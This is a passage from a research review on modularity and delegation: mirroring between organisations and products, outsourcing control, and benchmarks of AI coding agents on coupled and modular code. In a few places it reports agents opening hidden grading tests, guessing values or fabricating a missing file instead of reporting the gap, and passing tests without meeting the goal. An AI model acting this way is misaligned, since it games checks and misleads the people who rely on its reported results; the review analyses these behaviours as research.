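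Gnumeric has by far the highest propagation cost among the open products, so MacCormack and colleagues looked at who had written it. One person had made almost 40% of the changes and four people about 70%. In the Apache web server, which is also open and has a propagation cost below 1%, the top four accounted for less than 25%. Gnumeric's developers were evidently closer to a small firm than to a crowd of volunteers, which fits the hypothesis. However, the number of contributors had fallen from over 50 to between 10 and 15, and MacCormack and colleagues note that the tangled code may have put people off, in which case the design shaped the organisation.

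The same doubt applies to the whole comparison. Engineers who sit together may create more links between parts than volunteers who never meet, because they can easily ask a colleague for help. The founders of an open project may also choose a modular design because they need strangers to be able to contribute. Or volunteers may ignore projects with tangled code, so that only the modular ones grow. MacCormack and colleagues included only large, successful open projects, so their sample would look the same in all three cases.

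The matching wasn't perfect either. MacCormack and colleagues matched products by type and, where possible, by size, but didn't test whether the paired products had the same functions. Solaris has almost twice as many files as the version of Linux they compared it with. Firms guard their code, so for some products the researchers used the first version a company released publicly. Many open projects also started later, when their developers could learn from existing products.

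These results are compatible with the finding that open projects often don't mirror, because the two kinds of study measure different things. MacCormack and colleagues compared whole organisations with whole products, while most of the studies that found no mirroring looked at who worked with whom on which part within a project. Open-source code can be unusually modular even though its developers move freely between modules. The modularity may be what allows them to do this, since a newcomer can change one part without first learning the rest. An AI agent that starts a job with no memory of the project is in a similar position to the newcomer.

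### Working closely with outsiders

Some firms succeed when they hand over tightly coupled work. Colfer and Baldwin found nine studies in which firms succeeded without mirroring by using *relational contracts*, understandings that hold because both sides value the continuing relationship, whether or not a court could enforce them. Four more studies described successful firms that combined relational contracts with partial mirroring, in which a firm knows about more of the system than it builds.

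These firms needed reason to believe that each would act in good faith, and a shared understanding of what they were building. Toyota, Honda and Nissan met both needs by teaching their methods at their suppliers' plants and setting clear rules for sharing the savings. Apple and the manufacturer SCI agreed to assess together whether each other's innovations were feasible. The enforceable part of their contract committed Apple to buying parts from SCI for three years. The researchers who studied the contract thought its unenforceable terms were meant to let each firm learn how far it could trust the other.

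Chrysler first outsourced the windscreen wipers for the Jeep Cherokee as a module, relying on explicit interface specifications instead of a close relationship with the supplier. The specifications were not enough to make the work separable: the supplier misunderstood some of them, and the design failed. The two companies started again from scratch. This time their engineers met in person and spoke by telephone every day, and the design worked.

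Relational contracts are therefore an expensive exception to the idea that only modular work can go to outsiders. The firms that used them were mostly developing something new and difficult that required knowledge spread among several companies. Nobody knows how often such arrangements fail, because researchers tend to study successful firms. In the normative part of the review, successes outnumbered failures three to one.

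It's unclear how much of this could work with an AI agent. *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that groups of agents resemble human organisations in how they divide and coordinate work, but lack the motivation, trust and accountability that human organisations depend on. A supplier behaves well partly because it wants next year's order, and there is no obvious equivalent for an agent. The daily telephone calls are simpler to copy. An agent can easily ask questions throughout a job, if somebody is available to answer and the agent recognises when it has misunderstood.

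### Do AI agents resemble firms or open projects?

Like open-source volunteers, agents that share a code repository can read the code, change it, run the tests and undo the change. In other respects they are more like employees, since one person or company usually sets the goal, assigns the tasks and decides which agents may communicate.

Other agents fit neither description. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) considers two agents that work on the same code for different programmers and may not know about each other. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026) cites a count of 33,596 code changes proposed by agents, 79% of which were open at the same time as another agent's proposal. Stigmergy should work less well when agents' work overlaps like this, because each agent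 is reading code that doesn't yet include the other's change.

Another argument is that agents shouldn't need mirroring at all. In *Escaping the Anthropomorphic Trap*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) contend that programmers divide software into modules mainly because people can keep only a few things in mind at once. They argue that a language model can take in far more text at a time, so hiding information from it needlessly restricts what it can see. They propose that agents coordinate through the repository itself, much as open-source contributors do. If mirroring exists to save human attention, as Colfer and Baldwin believe, it might well weaken when attention is plentiful. But Wang and colleagues offer no experiment, and they accept that modules also limit unintended interactions and help with verification. The people who check the agents' work can also still keep only a few things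 in mind at once.

*When Agents Coordinate* (Destefanis and Aste, 2026) is the closest thing to a test. It recorded 1,902 runs in which agents worked on small programming tasks, mostly in teams. In one task, the agents held different pieces of a single specification and had to reconstruct the whole. In another, they held consecutive steps of a chain. Any agent could message any other. Because the researchers fixed the dependencies before watching who talked to whom, they could see how the dependencies affected communication, an effect the studies of firms could not isolate.

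With four agents and a shared specification, each agent kept up repeated contact with an average of 2.92 of its three teammates. In the chain, the average was 1.57. It would be 1.5 if agents in a four-step chain talked only to their immediate neighbours, so contact followed the structure of the work fairly closely, though in some groups of three, all the agents talked to each other. The setup also encouraged this pattern, because the instructions for each step named only the step just before it.

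In a longer chain of sixteen agents with one step each, agents kept up repeated contact with an average of only 0.28 teammates. They mostly made announcements to the whole team and passed their work along in files, and all 20 teams succeeded. So the agents behaved rather like a mirrored firm in a small team and more like an open project in a large one.

By contrast, on an eight-step chain for calculating invoices, teams of two or four agents succeeded in nine runs out of ten, while teams of eight failed every time, always because of rounding. The agent calculating the tax had instructions to pass it on unrounded, and the agent formatting the invoice had instructions to round once at the end. In the smaller teams, one agent did both steps and could see how the two instructions fitted together. The teams of eight discussed rounding in every run and still got it wrong. Communication between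 the two agents did not make up for dividing the steps between them, which supports the normative form of the hypothesis. The success of the sixteen-agent teams suggests that dividing work finely does little harm unless it splits a decision between agents.

All these runs used one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on artificial tasks. In 234 of them, an agent found and opened the hidden tests that the researchers used for grading, so the successes are less informative than the failures.

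The influence Conway described, of an organisation's structure on the design of its systems, may be weaker among agents than among people. A firm's departments are slow to change, but *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026) finds that an agent can switch roles freely, so whoever runs the agents can regroup them to suit each job. However, the agents still work within a human organisation. *A Contract-Centered Architecture for Scalable and Manageable Agentic Runtimes* (2026) warns that an unclear handoff between a company's departments can become a hidden dependency in its agent system. *Arbiter* (2026) reports contradictory standing instructions in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and suggests that they read like the work of separate teams, but this is a guess from the text, with no evidence about who wrote it. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) proposes a proper test of whether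 patterns of delegation and shared context among agents help to explain which parts of a program change together, after accounting for communication between people. Its authors have not yet run the test.

For most other kinds of work, the evidence from firms is thin. Colfer and Baldwin's sample was not random, and half of its entries by industry came from information industries, with software the largest group. Banking had two entries, and healthcare and professional services had one each. The review also measured ties between people, and it isn't clear what would count as a shared workplace or a common employer for two agents. Most importantly for delegation, the 13 studies in which companies outsourced modular components show what the buyers handed over, but not how closely the buyers had to watch their suppliers or how much they still needed to know about the work.

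## Does modular work need less supervision when outsiders do it?

A company that outsources a modular component still has to decide how closely to watch the supplier. Researchers have studied that decision in software contracts, which are probably the closest human precedent for handing work to an AI agent. They call supervising how the contractor does the work *process control*, and judging what the contractor delivers *outcome control*. A couple ordering a cake would be using process control if they watched the baker mix the batter, and outcome control if they only tasted a finished sample.

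### Watching the work or judging the result

Tiwana (2008), in *Does technological modularity substitute for control?*, examined 120 software outsourcing alliances. Process control, outcome control and modularity were each associated with better performance. Process control made less difference in the more modular alliances, but modularity did not reduce the effect of outcome control.

Suppose, for illustration, that close supervision of the process adds ten points to the score of a tightly coupled project but only four to the score of a modular one, and that careful judgement of the results adds ten points to both. A client who moves from tightly coupled to modular work would then lose little by cutting back on supervision, but as much as before by cutting back on judging the results. This is probably because many of the contractor's decisions in tightly coupled work affect the client's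 other software, so the client benefits from hearing about them early. In modular work, most of those decisions affect only the module, but the finished module still has to work with the client's other software.

This suggests that when an AI agent's task is modular, people gain less from following its steps but just as much from testing its results. A team short of reviewers could reasonably read fewer of the agent's logs on modular tasks but keep all the tests.

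Tiwana calls modularity and control imperfect substitutes, so the team may still need to supervise modular work to some extent. Measures of performance can also leave out harm done during the work. An agent might deliver a flawless report after deleting somebody else's folder while gathering the data, and no test of the report would reveal the deletion.

The finding also concerns how much checking helps, not how hard it is. Testing a module could take far less work than testing tangled code and still be just as valuable. So the 120 alliances support the idea that modular work needs less supervision of one kind, but they don't settle whether it is easier to check. Nobody assigned the levels of control at random, and clients may supervise most closely when a project is already in trouble, which would make supervision look less useful than it is.

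Clients may also try to control outsiders and fail. *Control in Internal and Outsourced Software Projects* (Tiwana and Keil, 2009) compared 57 outsourced projects with 79 internal ones. Organisations attempted more control over outsiders than over their own staff, yet control improved performance only in the internal projects. Tiwana and Keil explain that clients attempt control because they fear what an outsider might do, but achieve it only if they have the necessary information and social ties.

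This result is hard to reconcile with the finding from the 120 alliances, where both kinds of control helped outsourced work. Differences in the samples or measures may explain the conflict. Until it is resolved, the exact split between process and outcome control deserves little weight. An AI agent may provide the needed information better than a distant contractor, since software can record every command the agent runs, but somebody still has to understand the record.

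### What each side needs to know

If modular work is easier to delegate because the delegate needs to know less, contractors on modular projects should need less information from their clients. Tiwana (2008), in *Does interfirm modularity complement ignorance?*, tested this on 209 alliances between American firms and software companies in Russia, Ireland and India. The clients had to share enough private knowledge for the contractor to do the job, but the contractor might misuse that knowledge. Tiwana found strong support for the idea that modularity reduces the need to share it.

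An agent's client faces much the same choice when deciding which files and accounts the agent may open. If the task is modular, the client can withhold more without harming the work, which also limits what the agent can leak or damage. But the contractors in these alliances lacked knowledge only of their clients' affairs. They were professional programmers, and they still needed to know how to program when the work was modular.

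Clients seem to benefit from knowing about the contractor's work. Tiwana and Keil (2006), in *Does Peripheral Knowledge Complement Control?*, studied 59 software outsourcing alliances and found that a client's knowledge of the outsourced field made outcome control more effective, but didn't do the same for process control. Judging a result can take expertise, even though supervising another expert's methods would seem to require it more. For example, a client ordering cake for eighty people can count the portions without knowing about baking, but needs some knowledge of it to ask whether buttercream will hold up in a hot marquee.

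These results suggest that modularity lets the contractor know less about the client's business but leaves the client relying on outcome control, which works better when the client understands the contractor's trade. This is an inference from findings in separate samples, and neither study tested it. If it holds for AI agents, a company that delegates all its programming and then lets its programmers go may be unable to recognise bad software that it has the right to reject.

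### Firms that know more than they make

Many companies keep expertise in work they have outsourced. In *Knowledge specialization, organizational coupling, and the boundaries of the firm*, Brusoni, Prencipe and Pavitt (2001) studied aircraft engine control systems and gave two reasons why firms "know more than they make". The technologies in a complex product advance at different speeds, so parts that used to fit together may stop fitting, and the parts may affect each other in ways nobody predicted. In *Unpacking the Black Box of Modularity*, Brusoni and Prencipe (2001) reached a similar conclusion from aircraft engines and chemical plants, arguing that a modular design does not by itself coordinate the companies that build it.

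Prencipe (2004), in *Change, Coordination, and Capabilities*, describes how one engine maker, which he calls Company C, kept this kind of knowledge. It had always bought its control systems from independent suppliers. When digital electronics replaced the old hydromechanical controls, Company C lacked the skills to follow the change and fell behind its two main rivals. It continued to outsource the manufacturing but built up its own expertise, partly through long-term research partnerships with universities, and eventually caught up. Its engineers needed to understand the components well enough to specify, assess and test them.

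Company C's patents show this effort. Prencipe uses an index that measures how heavily a firm's patents concentrate on one technology relative to other firms in the industry, where 1 is the average. Company C's index for control systems rose from 0.62 in 1977–86 to 1.08 in 1987–96. The engine makers also varied how much they did themselves to avoid losing the skill. They only wrote the requirements for some engines, then might take on most of the development for the next.

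This is partial mirroring. Colfer and Baldwin found it in 20 of the 64 studies of firms' performance they reviewed, and the firms did well in all 20. In ten other studies, firms did badly after modularising too early, and had to deal with hidden dependencies as these surfaced.

Colfer and Baldwin suspect that this perfect record reflects researchers' preference for studying successful firms. Akira Takeishi's study of Japanese carmakers, which Prencipe cites, is less open to this objection because it compared stronger and weaker performers. The carmakers that developed better components had kept knowledge of both the overall design and the parts they outsourced.

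### The mirroring trap

The opposite of partial mirroring is knowing only about one's own module. Colfer and Baldwin found five studies of what they call the *mirroring trap*, in which people organised around the current modules miss problems or opportunities that cut across them. For example, established makers of photolithographic equipment, which prints circuit patterns onto chips, were well organised for their existing products. But they failed to see the advantages of new designs that changed how the components fitted together.

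The most serious case in the review is the grounding of two aircraft fleets because of design flaws. Prencipe probably describes the same episode. In 1997 Cathay Pacific and Dragonair grounded their 15 Airbus A330s with Rolls-Royce Trent 700 engines after repeated gearbox trouble, as Aviation Week reported in *Cathay Pacific, Dragonair Ground A330 Fleets For Engine Problems*.

The external gearbox had looked like an ideal module. Its technologies had been stable for twenty years, and engineers understood its interface with the engine so well that engine makers had outsourced its design and manufacture to specialists. When a generation of much larger engines required new gearboxes, Company A developed its gearbox with a supplier that shared the risk and revenue, and the two firms' engineers worked in the same place. Company B used a supplier from its own group, and Company C used an ordinary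 contract. The engines of A and C had gearbox problems, while B's performed well.

Prencipe thought A and C had reduced their involvement in gearboxes so far that they could no longer integrate one into a new engine. The technical director of Company C, which had worked hard to understand control systems, agreed: "We kept outsourcing gearboxes, and we have lost the ability to integrate them!" Company A's failure suggests that working side by side with a supplier doesn't make up for lost expertise.

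Three companies are a small sample, and the patent figures are mixed. Company C's index for gearboxes fell from 1.15 to 0.96 and Company B's rose from 0.80 to 1.03, as expected, but Company A's also rose, from 0.84 to 0.94. The fault in the grounded aircraft may also have been fairly ordinary, and it looks at least partly like a mistake inside the module. FlightGlobal reported that the lubrication system left a 20-millimetre gap between the oil jet and a bearing, which overheated. The repair used an oil feed from the gearbox of the larger Trent 800, so the size of the engine can't be the whole explanation. Even so, a buyer with its own gearbox experts would have been more likely to question the gap before the aircraft flew.

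### Faulty boards that came back as new

A computer company that outsourced repairs had a similar problem with checking. *Performing Modularity* (D'Adderio and Pollock, 2014) draws on three years of observation at the company, which made high-end servers that could each hold up to 36 circuit boards. The company was so committed to modularity that its chief executive liked to compare its products to Lego. After a slump in the industry, it stopped repairing boards itself and instead returned each failed board to the supplier, which automatically sent a replacement.

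The server company tested each board inside a running server, but the supplier could only run basic tests on the board alone. If a fault appeared only when the board interacted with other components, the supplier often found nothing wrong. It then gave the board a new serial number and shipped it back as new. The server company could not tell that the board had failed before, so it put the board into another server, where it would almost certainly fail again.

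The test of the whole server kept catching the bad boards but didn't reveal the cause, so technicians guessed which component was to blame and swapped it. The supplier was responsible for finding the cause but had no test that could expose it. Giving the supplier better tests would have meant teaching it much about the server's design, which the company regarded as a competitive advantage. A contractor's ignorance of the larger design usually makes modular outsourcing attractive, but here it prevented the supplier from correcting its work.

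The arrangement also discouraged the company from looking for the problem. Tracking each board would have cost money and might have made the company pay for boards damaged on its own premises. After an investigation, the company took back repairs for some of the most common faults but otherwise kept the system. An engineer there still hoped to make the boards freely interchangeable, but admitted that for now some parts might have to be tested as a matching set.

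This is only one company, but the same loop can occur wherever the person who fixes a part can't run the test that it failed. With an AI agent, the remedy is fairly simple if the client can afford it. The client lets the agent run the test of the whole system and keeps a record of what failed.

### Small steps with a check on each

Companies that hire online crowd workers usually can't rely on a long relationship with them, so crowd work is closer to AI delegation than most outsourcing is. One response is to divide the work into very small steps and check each one. Bernstein, Little and colleagues built *Soylent*, a word processor that lets writers send passages to workers on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. The workers shorten or proofread the text in three stages, a pattern called *Find-Fix-Verify*. Workers in the first stage find the places that need attention, those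 in the second propose changes, and those in the third judge whether the changes are acceptable.

The pattern delegates the checking along with the work, so the writer doesn't have to supervise anyone. But a reviewer at the last stage can only reject bad changes, and an error that nobody marks at the first stage never reaches the reviewer. According to a student summary, *Reflection on "Soylent"*, the proofreading tool caught 67% of errors, and workers understood 88% of the writers' custom requests. About a third of the errors survived even in proofreading, where most corrections don't affect one another.

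Design and engineering are harder to divide in this way. In *Expert Crowdsourcing with Flash Teams*, Retelny, Robaszkiewicz and colleagues tried replacing anonymous crowds with paid experts, who worked through a sequence of modular tasks joined by hand-offs. Software could manage the sequence. Retelny and two of those colleagues, Valentine and Bernstein, later argued in *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough* (2018) that fixed crowdsourcing workflows have a basic limit because they constrain complex work.

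Suppose a team is building a website, and the person writing the payment page discovers that customers need to pay in instalments. That affects the layout, the database and the confirmation emails, but the workflow only requires a payment page. The worker can deliver the page and pass the check without telling anyone about the instalments, leaving everyone else working to an outdated plan. More checks of the same kind wouldn't help, because they would only confirm that each person had followed the plan.

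Designers of AI systems already borrow methods from crowdsourcing. *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows* (2023) reviews 107 papers to determine how methods such as collecting several answers to the same question can be adapted to chains of language-model calls. These chains presumably have the same limits as crowdsourcing workflows, unless an agent partway through the chain can change the plan.

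### Where agents differ from contractors

Much of the theory behind process control assumes that contractors are tempted to do less work than they are paid for. An agent isn't paid, so it has no reason to pad its hours. If shirking were the only reason to watch contractors, clients could watch agents less. But agents sometimes pass the tests without doing what the client wanted, and their steps may reveal this when their results don't. Process control could then matter more for an agent than for a contractor on the same modular job, which is a good reason not to apply Tiwana's result directly to agents.

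Contracts also work differently with agents. The server company could return a faulty board at the supplier's expense, so weak checking cost it little. An agent can't compensate anyone, so the client bears the cost of the agent's mistakes unless the company that provides it agrees to pay. This makes careful checking more valuable. It also removes one of the server company's reasons for losing track of faulty boards, since the client gains nothing by pretending that the mistakes are someone else's responsibility.

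Some knowledge never gets into a specification. Technicians at the server company could judge a machine partly by its temperature and hum. A contractor who has worked in the same trade for years may share that kind of knowledge with the client, while an agent has to rely mostly on what people have written down. Modularity reduces how much the two sides need to share, but it doesn't help the client's staff keep their own judgement, which they acquired partly by doing the work. It may be worth copying the engine makers, who took on more of the development from time to time, although this gives up some of the savings from delegation.

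Finally, agents are fast. A client can visit a contractor every week and see most of what matters, but an agent may take hundreds of steps in the time it takes to arrange a meeting, so people have to read the record afterwards or use software to monitor for problems. But rejecting a result causes much less delay. When the Jeep's windscreen wipers failed, two companies had to start again, while an agent can make another attempt within minutes.

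Easy retries make a weak test less reliable. Suppose a test wrongly passes one faulty piece of work in ten, and an agent that can't do the job keeps submitting different faulty versions. If the test's errors are independent, the chance that at least one of ten versions passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A reviewer who sees only the version that passed will trust it too much, just as the server company trusted boards with new serial numbers. A record of nine earlier failures would give the reviewer good reason to check the tenth attempt more carefully.

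## Do AI agents do better on loosely coupled work?

Human contractors are only a rough guide to AI agents, so the claim that modular work is easier to delegate should be tested on agents directly. A good test would follow Parnas, who divided the same index program in two ways without changing what it did. Researchers would write many programs in two versions, one tightly coupled and one modular, and ask the same agents to make the same changes to both.

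Nobody seems to have directly tested whether AI agents do better on loosely coupled work. Existing studies control what an agent needs to know, compare programs that differ in something close to coupling, or measure agents on large systems without a loosely coupled system for comparison.

### What an agent needs to know to make a change

*The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, 2026) describes a programming task as a graph of coupled facts. A fact might be a function's name, a setting, a written rule or a test's expected result. Two facts are linked if they must stay consistent when one of them changes. The graph can include links that a dependency matrix built from the code would miss, because a written rule can connect two files that never refer to each other.

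An agent can get a fact in two ways. The fact may be in its context, the text the model has in front of it, because the agent read a file or somebody put the fact in the instructions. Or the model may remember it from training. *Coherence debt* is the number of facts a change requires that come from neither source:

D = |C ∖ (R ∪ K)|

Here C is the set of required facts, R is the set in context, and K is the set the model remembers. Suppose a change to a payment page requires five facts, and the agent has read three and remembers one of the others. The debt is 1, and the agent has to guess the fifth fact.

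In these terms, modularity helps by making C smaller. Coupling does no harm by itself, since a change that requires fifty facts has no debt if the agent has all fifty. To test this, Mohammadi and colleagues invented four programming libraries that no model could have memorized and asked models to update code from each library's old version to its new one. With only a description of the job, the models met none of the 12 requirements in any of 154 trials. With the rules and the code in the prompt, they met at least nine in 299 of 300 trials and all 12 in 213.

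Coupled code can seem easier to work on than it is when a model remembers it from training. Without access to any files, models updating code that used Pydantic, a popular Python library for checking data, usually passed 53 of 79 tests. When the researchers renamed everything in the library, the usual score fell to 24. Agents may therefore do better on famous open-source projects than on a company's private code with the same structure.

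### Taking facts away

The main experiment used small programs made of eight groups of three Python files. The files in each group depended on one random number, kept in a separate file, and each group had four tests. Mohammadi and colleagues removed the number from some of the groups and hid the tests from the agent.

| Groups with the number missing | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
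| Tests passed, out of 32 (median) | 32 | 24 | 16 | 8 | 0 |

Each missing number made all four tests in its group fail and didn't affect the other groups. Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that the damage from missing facts adds up and doesn't compound, but this largely follows from the way they built the programs, in which no group depended on another. If all 24 files had depended on the same number, removing it would have made all 32 tests fail. The experiment demonstrates well how modules limit the damage from missing information, much as Hora's subassemblies limited the damage from interruptions, but it can't show what happens when groups depend on one another.

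When all eight numbers were missing, the right response was to stop and report the problem. Agents did this in only 17 of 46 trials. In most of the others they carried on, such as by guessing a value or leaving a placeholder, and in three trials the agent created the missing file and made up its contents. Anthropic's Opus reported the problem in all eight of its trials and Fable in six of eight, while the smaller Sonnet and Haiku reported it in two trials and one trial respectively. GPT-5 and GLM-5.2 never reported it in their combined 14 trials. Agents that didn't report the problem did not always produce wrong work, since in a related comparison about 60% of trials with everything missing contained no edits.

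When a task turns out to depend on a fact the agent doesn't have, the agent can stop and ask somebody for it. If it guesses instead, a reviewer has to find the mistake, and a made-up number looks much like a real one. This bears on the second claim, that modular work is easier to check, because an agent that needs fewer outside facts has fewer occasions to guess.

### Instructions that have gone out of date

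An agent that has the facts may still go wrong when two sources disagree. Mohammadi and colleagues gave agents a written coding standard that contradicted the existing code on points such as whether to store money as whole cents. The agents followed the standard in all 39 trials, even when it required the worse practice.

They then compared three conditions in which the existing code showed the better practice. Agents wrote the better form every time when a standard agreed with the code, 33% of the time when there was no standard, and never when a standard demanded the worse form. Deleting an outdated standard would therefore have been better than leaving it in place.

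This complicates the idea that work is safer to delegate if somebody has already divided it. Work that was divided long ago often comes with old documents, and the parts may have changed since those were written. These agents followed the manual even when every file contradicted it, whereas a human programmer might have asked which was right. Whoever delegates the work therefore needs to check that its interface descriptions are still accurate.

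### Coupled and independent tasks side by side

A much smaller experiment compared coupled work with independent work directly. The coupled task was to update two applications to a new version of Pydantic. The independent task was to fix 12 modules that shared no names and did not import one another. The coding agents Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex did each task both as a single agent and with the work split among subagents (agents started by another agent).

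| Successful runs | Claude, unsplit | Claude, split | Codex, unsplit | Codex, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coupled update | 1 of 3 | 1 of 6 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 6 |
| Independent fixes | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Splitting the coupled task seems to have hurt Codex, while splitting the independent one did no harm and let Claude finish 30% faster. This fits the theory, but there were very few runs. On the coupled task, Codex succeeded in all three unsplit runs and two of the six split runs. If splitting made no difference, five successes spread at random over nine runs would include all three unsplit runs about 12% of the time. Mohammadi and colleagues treat these runs as exploratory. *RefactorPlatform* (2026) has a larger sample. Its agents completed 66% of 100 restructuring tasks when they used subagents and 86% when they didn't.

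The unsplit columns come closest to testing whether a single agent does better on loosely coupled work. Claude did better on the loosely coupled task, while Codex succeeded every time on both tasks. But the coupled task also had many more tests to pass, and its files contained irrelevant code, so even a clear difference might have had little to do with coupling.

### Two null results on ordinary software

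Mohammadi and colleagues also looked for coherence debt in real projects and didn't find it. They ran four combinations of model and agent software on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of problems that developers had reported in open-source Python projects. Nobody had listed the facts each change required, so for each file an agent changed, they instead calculated the share of directly connected files that the agent had recently read. They counted two files as connected if one imported the other.

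If coherence debt causes failures and this score captures it, successful runs should have higher scores than failed ones. But in the 122 runs with usable records, a successful run scored higher than a failed one only about 49% of the time, no better than chance. With an earlier version of the score, the figure was more than 92%, but only because that version included information about how the run ended.

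Import links were a poor substitute for the true dependencies. In the artificial programs, where the researchers knew the true dependencies, import links revealed only 40% of them, and 60% of the links were irrelevant. The models may also have remembered the popular projects and had little need to read the files. Both explanations are plausible, but they don't support the theory, because they explain only why the test might have missed an effect.

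Or perhaps coupling is seldom the problem in tasks like these. The typical SWE-bench Verified solution changes 25 lines in two files, according to *Lolbench* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Tasks in the related SWE-bench Pro are larger, but *How Should Agents See Code?* (2026) finds that agents' failures there often have little to do with finding their way around the code. Their success rate was between 44.3% and 50.6% with different maps of the code, including one of its dependencies, and 49.0% without a map. A map did help an agent finish one task, confined to a single module, in 18 steps instead of about 80.

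These results deserve as much weight as the withholding experiment. That experiment shows that agents fail when someone withholds a fact they need and can't work out. It doesn't measure how often agents fail for this reason in ordinary work, which may not be very often on small repairs.

### Large changes to large systems

Missing information seems to matter more when a change affects much of a large system. Peng and colleagues built LoLBench from 100 such changes to well-known software, including the Python language and the cluster manager Kubernetes. Each task starts from a proposal that project members wrote before the work began. The systems average 2.4 million lines of code, and the human solutions changed an average of 65 files. The difficulty lies in changes that cut across modules, although Peng and colleagues call this "modular development".

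The 28 agents tested were combinations of six models with different agent software. The best solved 14% of the tasks. Agents failed most often because they found only some of the places they needed to change. Apart from one that often ran out of time, the agents changed between 37% and 65% of the existing files that the human developers had changed. These figures may exaggerate the problem, since a different design could be correct without changing the same files. Agents also broke behaviour that should have stayed the same. Claude Code with Opus 5, one of the two best agents, passed only 73% of the tests for such behaviour, though some of the failures may have occurred because the software no longer ran at all.

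Peng and colleagues then gave three agents a list of files and a description of the interfaces, both taken from the human solution. Success rates rose from 14% to 34% for Opus 5 in Claude Code, from 3% to 25% for GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, and from 1% to 17% for DeepSeek V4 Flash in OpenCode. DeepSeek's cheap model did better with this help than Opus 5 did without it. Working out which parts a change affects and how they should connect is evidently a good deal of the job, although the list also gave away part of the answer. Even with this help, the best agent failed on about two-thirds of the tasks.

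Other studies describe similar mistakes. *SWE-Bench ProMax* (2026) finds that agents restructuring large programs often edit the central files correctly but miss settings, documentation and other code that uses those files. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) examines cases in which an agent broke something that had worked. In runs by single agents, 15 of the 27 breakages with an identifiable cause came from changes to code that every input passes through. Typically, the agent added a check for one feature that rejected valid inputs to another.

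None of these studies has a loosely coupled system of the same size for comparison, and size alone can make an agent fail. In *RepoMod-Bench*, Li, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) asked agents running late-2025 models to translate 21 whole programs into another programming language. The average share of tests passed fell from 91.3% for programs under 10,000 lines to 15.3% for those over 50,000. The agents often stopped early. In one task-management program they typically wrote 10 to 12 of more than 52 commands, which suggests poor planning or persistence more than trouble with dependencies.

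A smaller program shows the effect of coupling better. One agent translated a tool that counts lines of code. Nearly all of its work was correct, but the count was off by one. Almost everything the tool reports depends on that count, so 96% of the tests failed.

### Two versions of the same program

Comparing two versions of a program that behave identically removes the problem of size. Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) used six such pairs in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* AI agents made three of the pairs by cluttering a clean program, for instance by duplicating code, and three by cleaning up a messy one. Claude Code then attempted each of 33 tasks ten times on the clean version and ten times on the messy version, for 660 trials in all.

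The agents passed 91.3% of the tests on the cleaner versions and 92.1% on the messier ones, so cleaner code made no real difference to success. It did reduce the work: agents used 7 to 8% fewer tokens, the fragments of text a language model reads and writes, and went back to files they had already edited 34% less often. The reductions were largest on the 14 tasks that crossed module boundaries, where agents read 11% fewer tokens and returned to edited files about half as often. Results varied a great deal between tasks, and on 11 of the 27 main tasks agents read more when working on the cleaner version.

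Trivedi and Schmitt work for SonarSource, and they measured code cleanliness with its product, SonarQube. Their finding that cleanliness doesn't affect agents' success is more convincing because it doesn't favor their employer's product. But the study provides little evidence about modularity, because the researchers deliberately kept the architecture the same in both versions. Cleaner code is quicker to read, but changing one part still means changing the parts that depend on it. The researchers also didn't check whether agents had broken any of the program's existing tests, which is where hidden coupling would be most likely to show.

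Untidy code may be a bigger problem for weaker models. In *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (2026), five medium-sized models broke healthy code 15 to 30% less often than unhealthy code when restructuring it, while the stronger Sonnet showed no clear difference. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) finds that agent-written code is as good a starting point for the next agent as human-written code if it still passes the earlier tests, but two-thirds of the programs agents had worked on no longer passed them.

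*The Code of Theseus* (2026) comes closer to varying the structure itself. Agents rebuilt 29 software libraries with or without documents describing the original requirements and architecture. The documents made the new modules more like the old ones but didn't significantly change how many tests the agents passed. The average effect was likely between a loss of two percentage points and a gain of six.

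This is weak evidence against modularity, for two reasons. The structures hardly differed, with similarity to the original rising only from 0.77 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. And the agents were only building the libraries, whereas the modular version of Parnas's program had its advantage when it was changed later.

### Work that depends on other people

All of these studies concern dependencies inside software. An agent in a company also depends on people who have information it needs or must act before it can continue. Few prominent benchmarks include interdependence between tasks. Barres and colleagues found 19, of which only two involved coworkers in an organisation. The others used simulated customers, human collaborators or players in a game.

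One of the benchmarks they discuss, τ²-bench, varies how much the agent depends on another person while keeping the technical problem roughly the same. Agents succeed substantially less often on its customer-service tasks when they have to guide a simulated customer through some of the steps than when they do everything themselves. This is probably the closest thing to the missing experiment, and it supports the claim that coupled work is harder for agents. But the simulated customer is a language model that can misunderstand instructions, so some of the failures may not be the agent's. Victor Barres and his colleagues acknowledge that he also led the work on τ²-bench.

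Researchers could test interdependent work more widely than they do. Among 523 conference papers on benchmarks that dealt with organisations or games, 165 claimed to include interdependence. But these benchmarks rarely become prominent, so the scores that companies publish are little evidence of whether agents are getting better at such work.

### Do stronger models and longer context remove the penalty?

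Longer context removes one possible source of difficulty, limited memory. In experiments by Mohammadi and colleagues, agents used a fact just as reliably when 128,000 characters of irrelevant text separated it from the instruction that depended on it. They also followed sixteen rules, stated once, through as many as 96 unrelated tasks. These results support the argument by Wang and colleagues that agents don't need modules to protect a limited memory. However, the agents succeeded nearly every time, so the tests were too easy to reveal a small effect.

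The relevant fact still has to be in the agent's context. At roughly ten tokens a line, an average LoLBench system would take up 24 million tokens, while MiniMax M3, one of the models tested, has a context window of one million. Something therefore has to select what the agent sees, and selecting well requires knowing which parts of the system depend on which others. Extra text can also make agents less likely to succeed. On the Pydantic task, irrelevant documents that agents could skip did no harm, but when irrelevant code was inside the files they had to edit, Claude's successes fell from two of three runs to one of six, and Codex's from two of three to two of six. With so few runs, this is only weak evidence for Parnas's advice to hide what others don't need.

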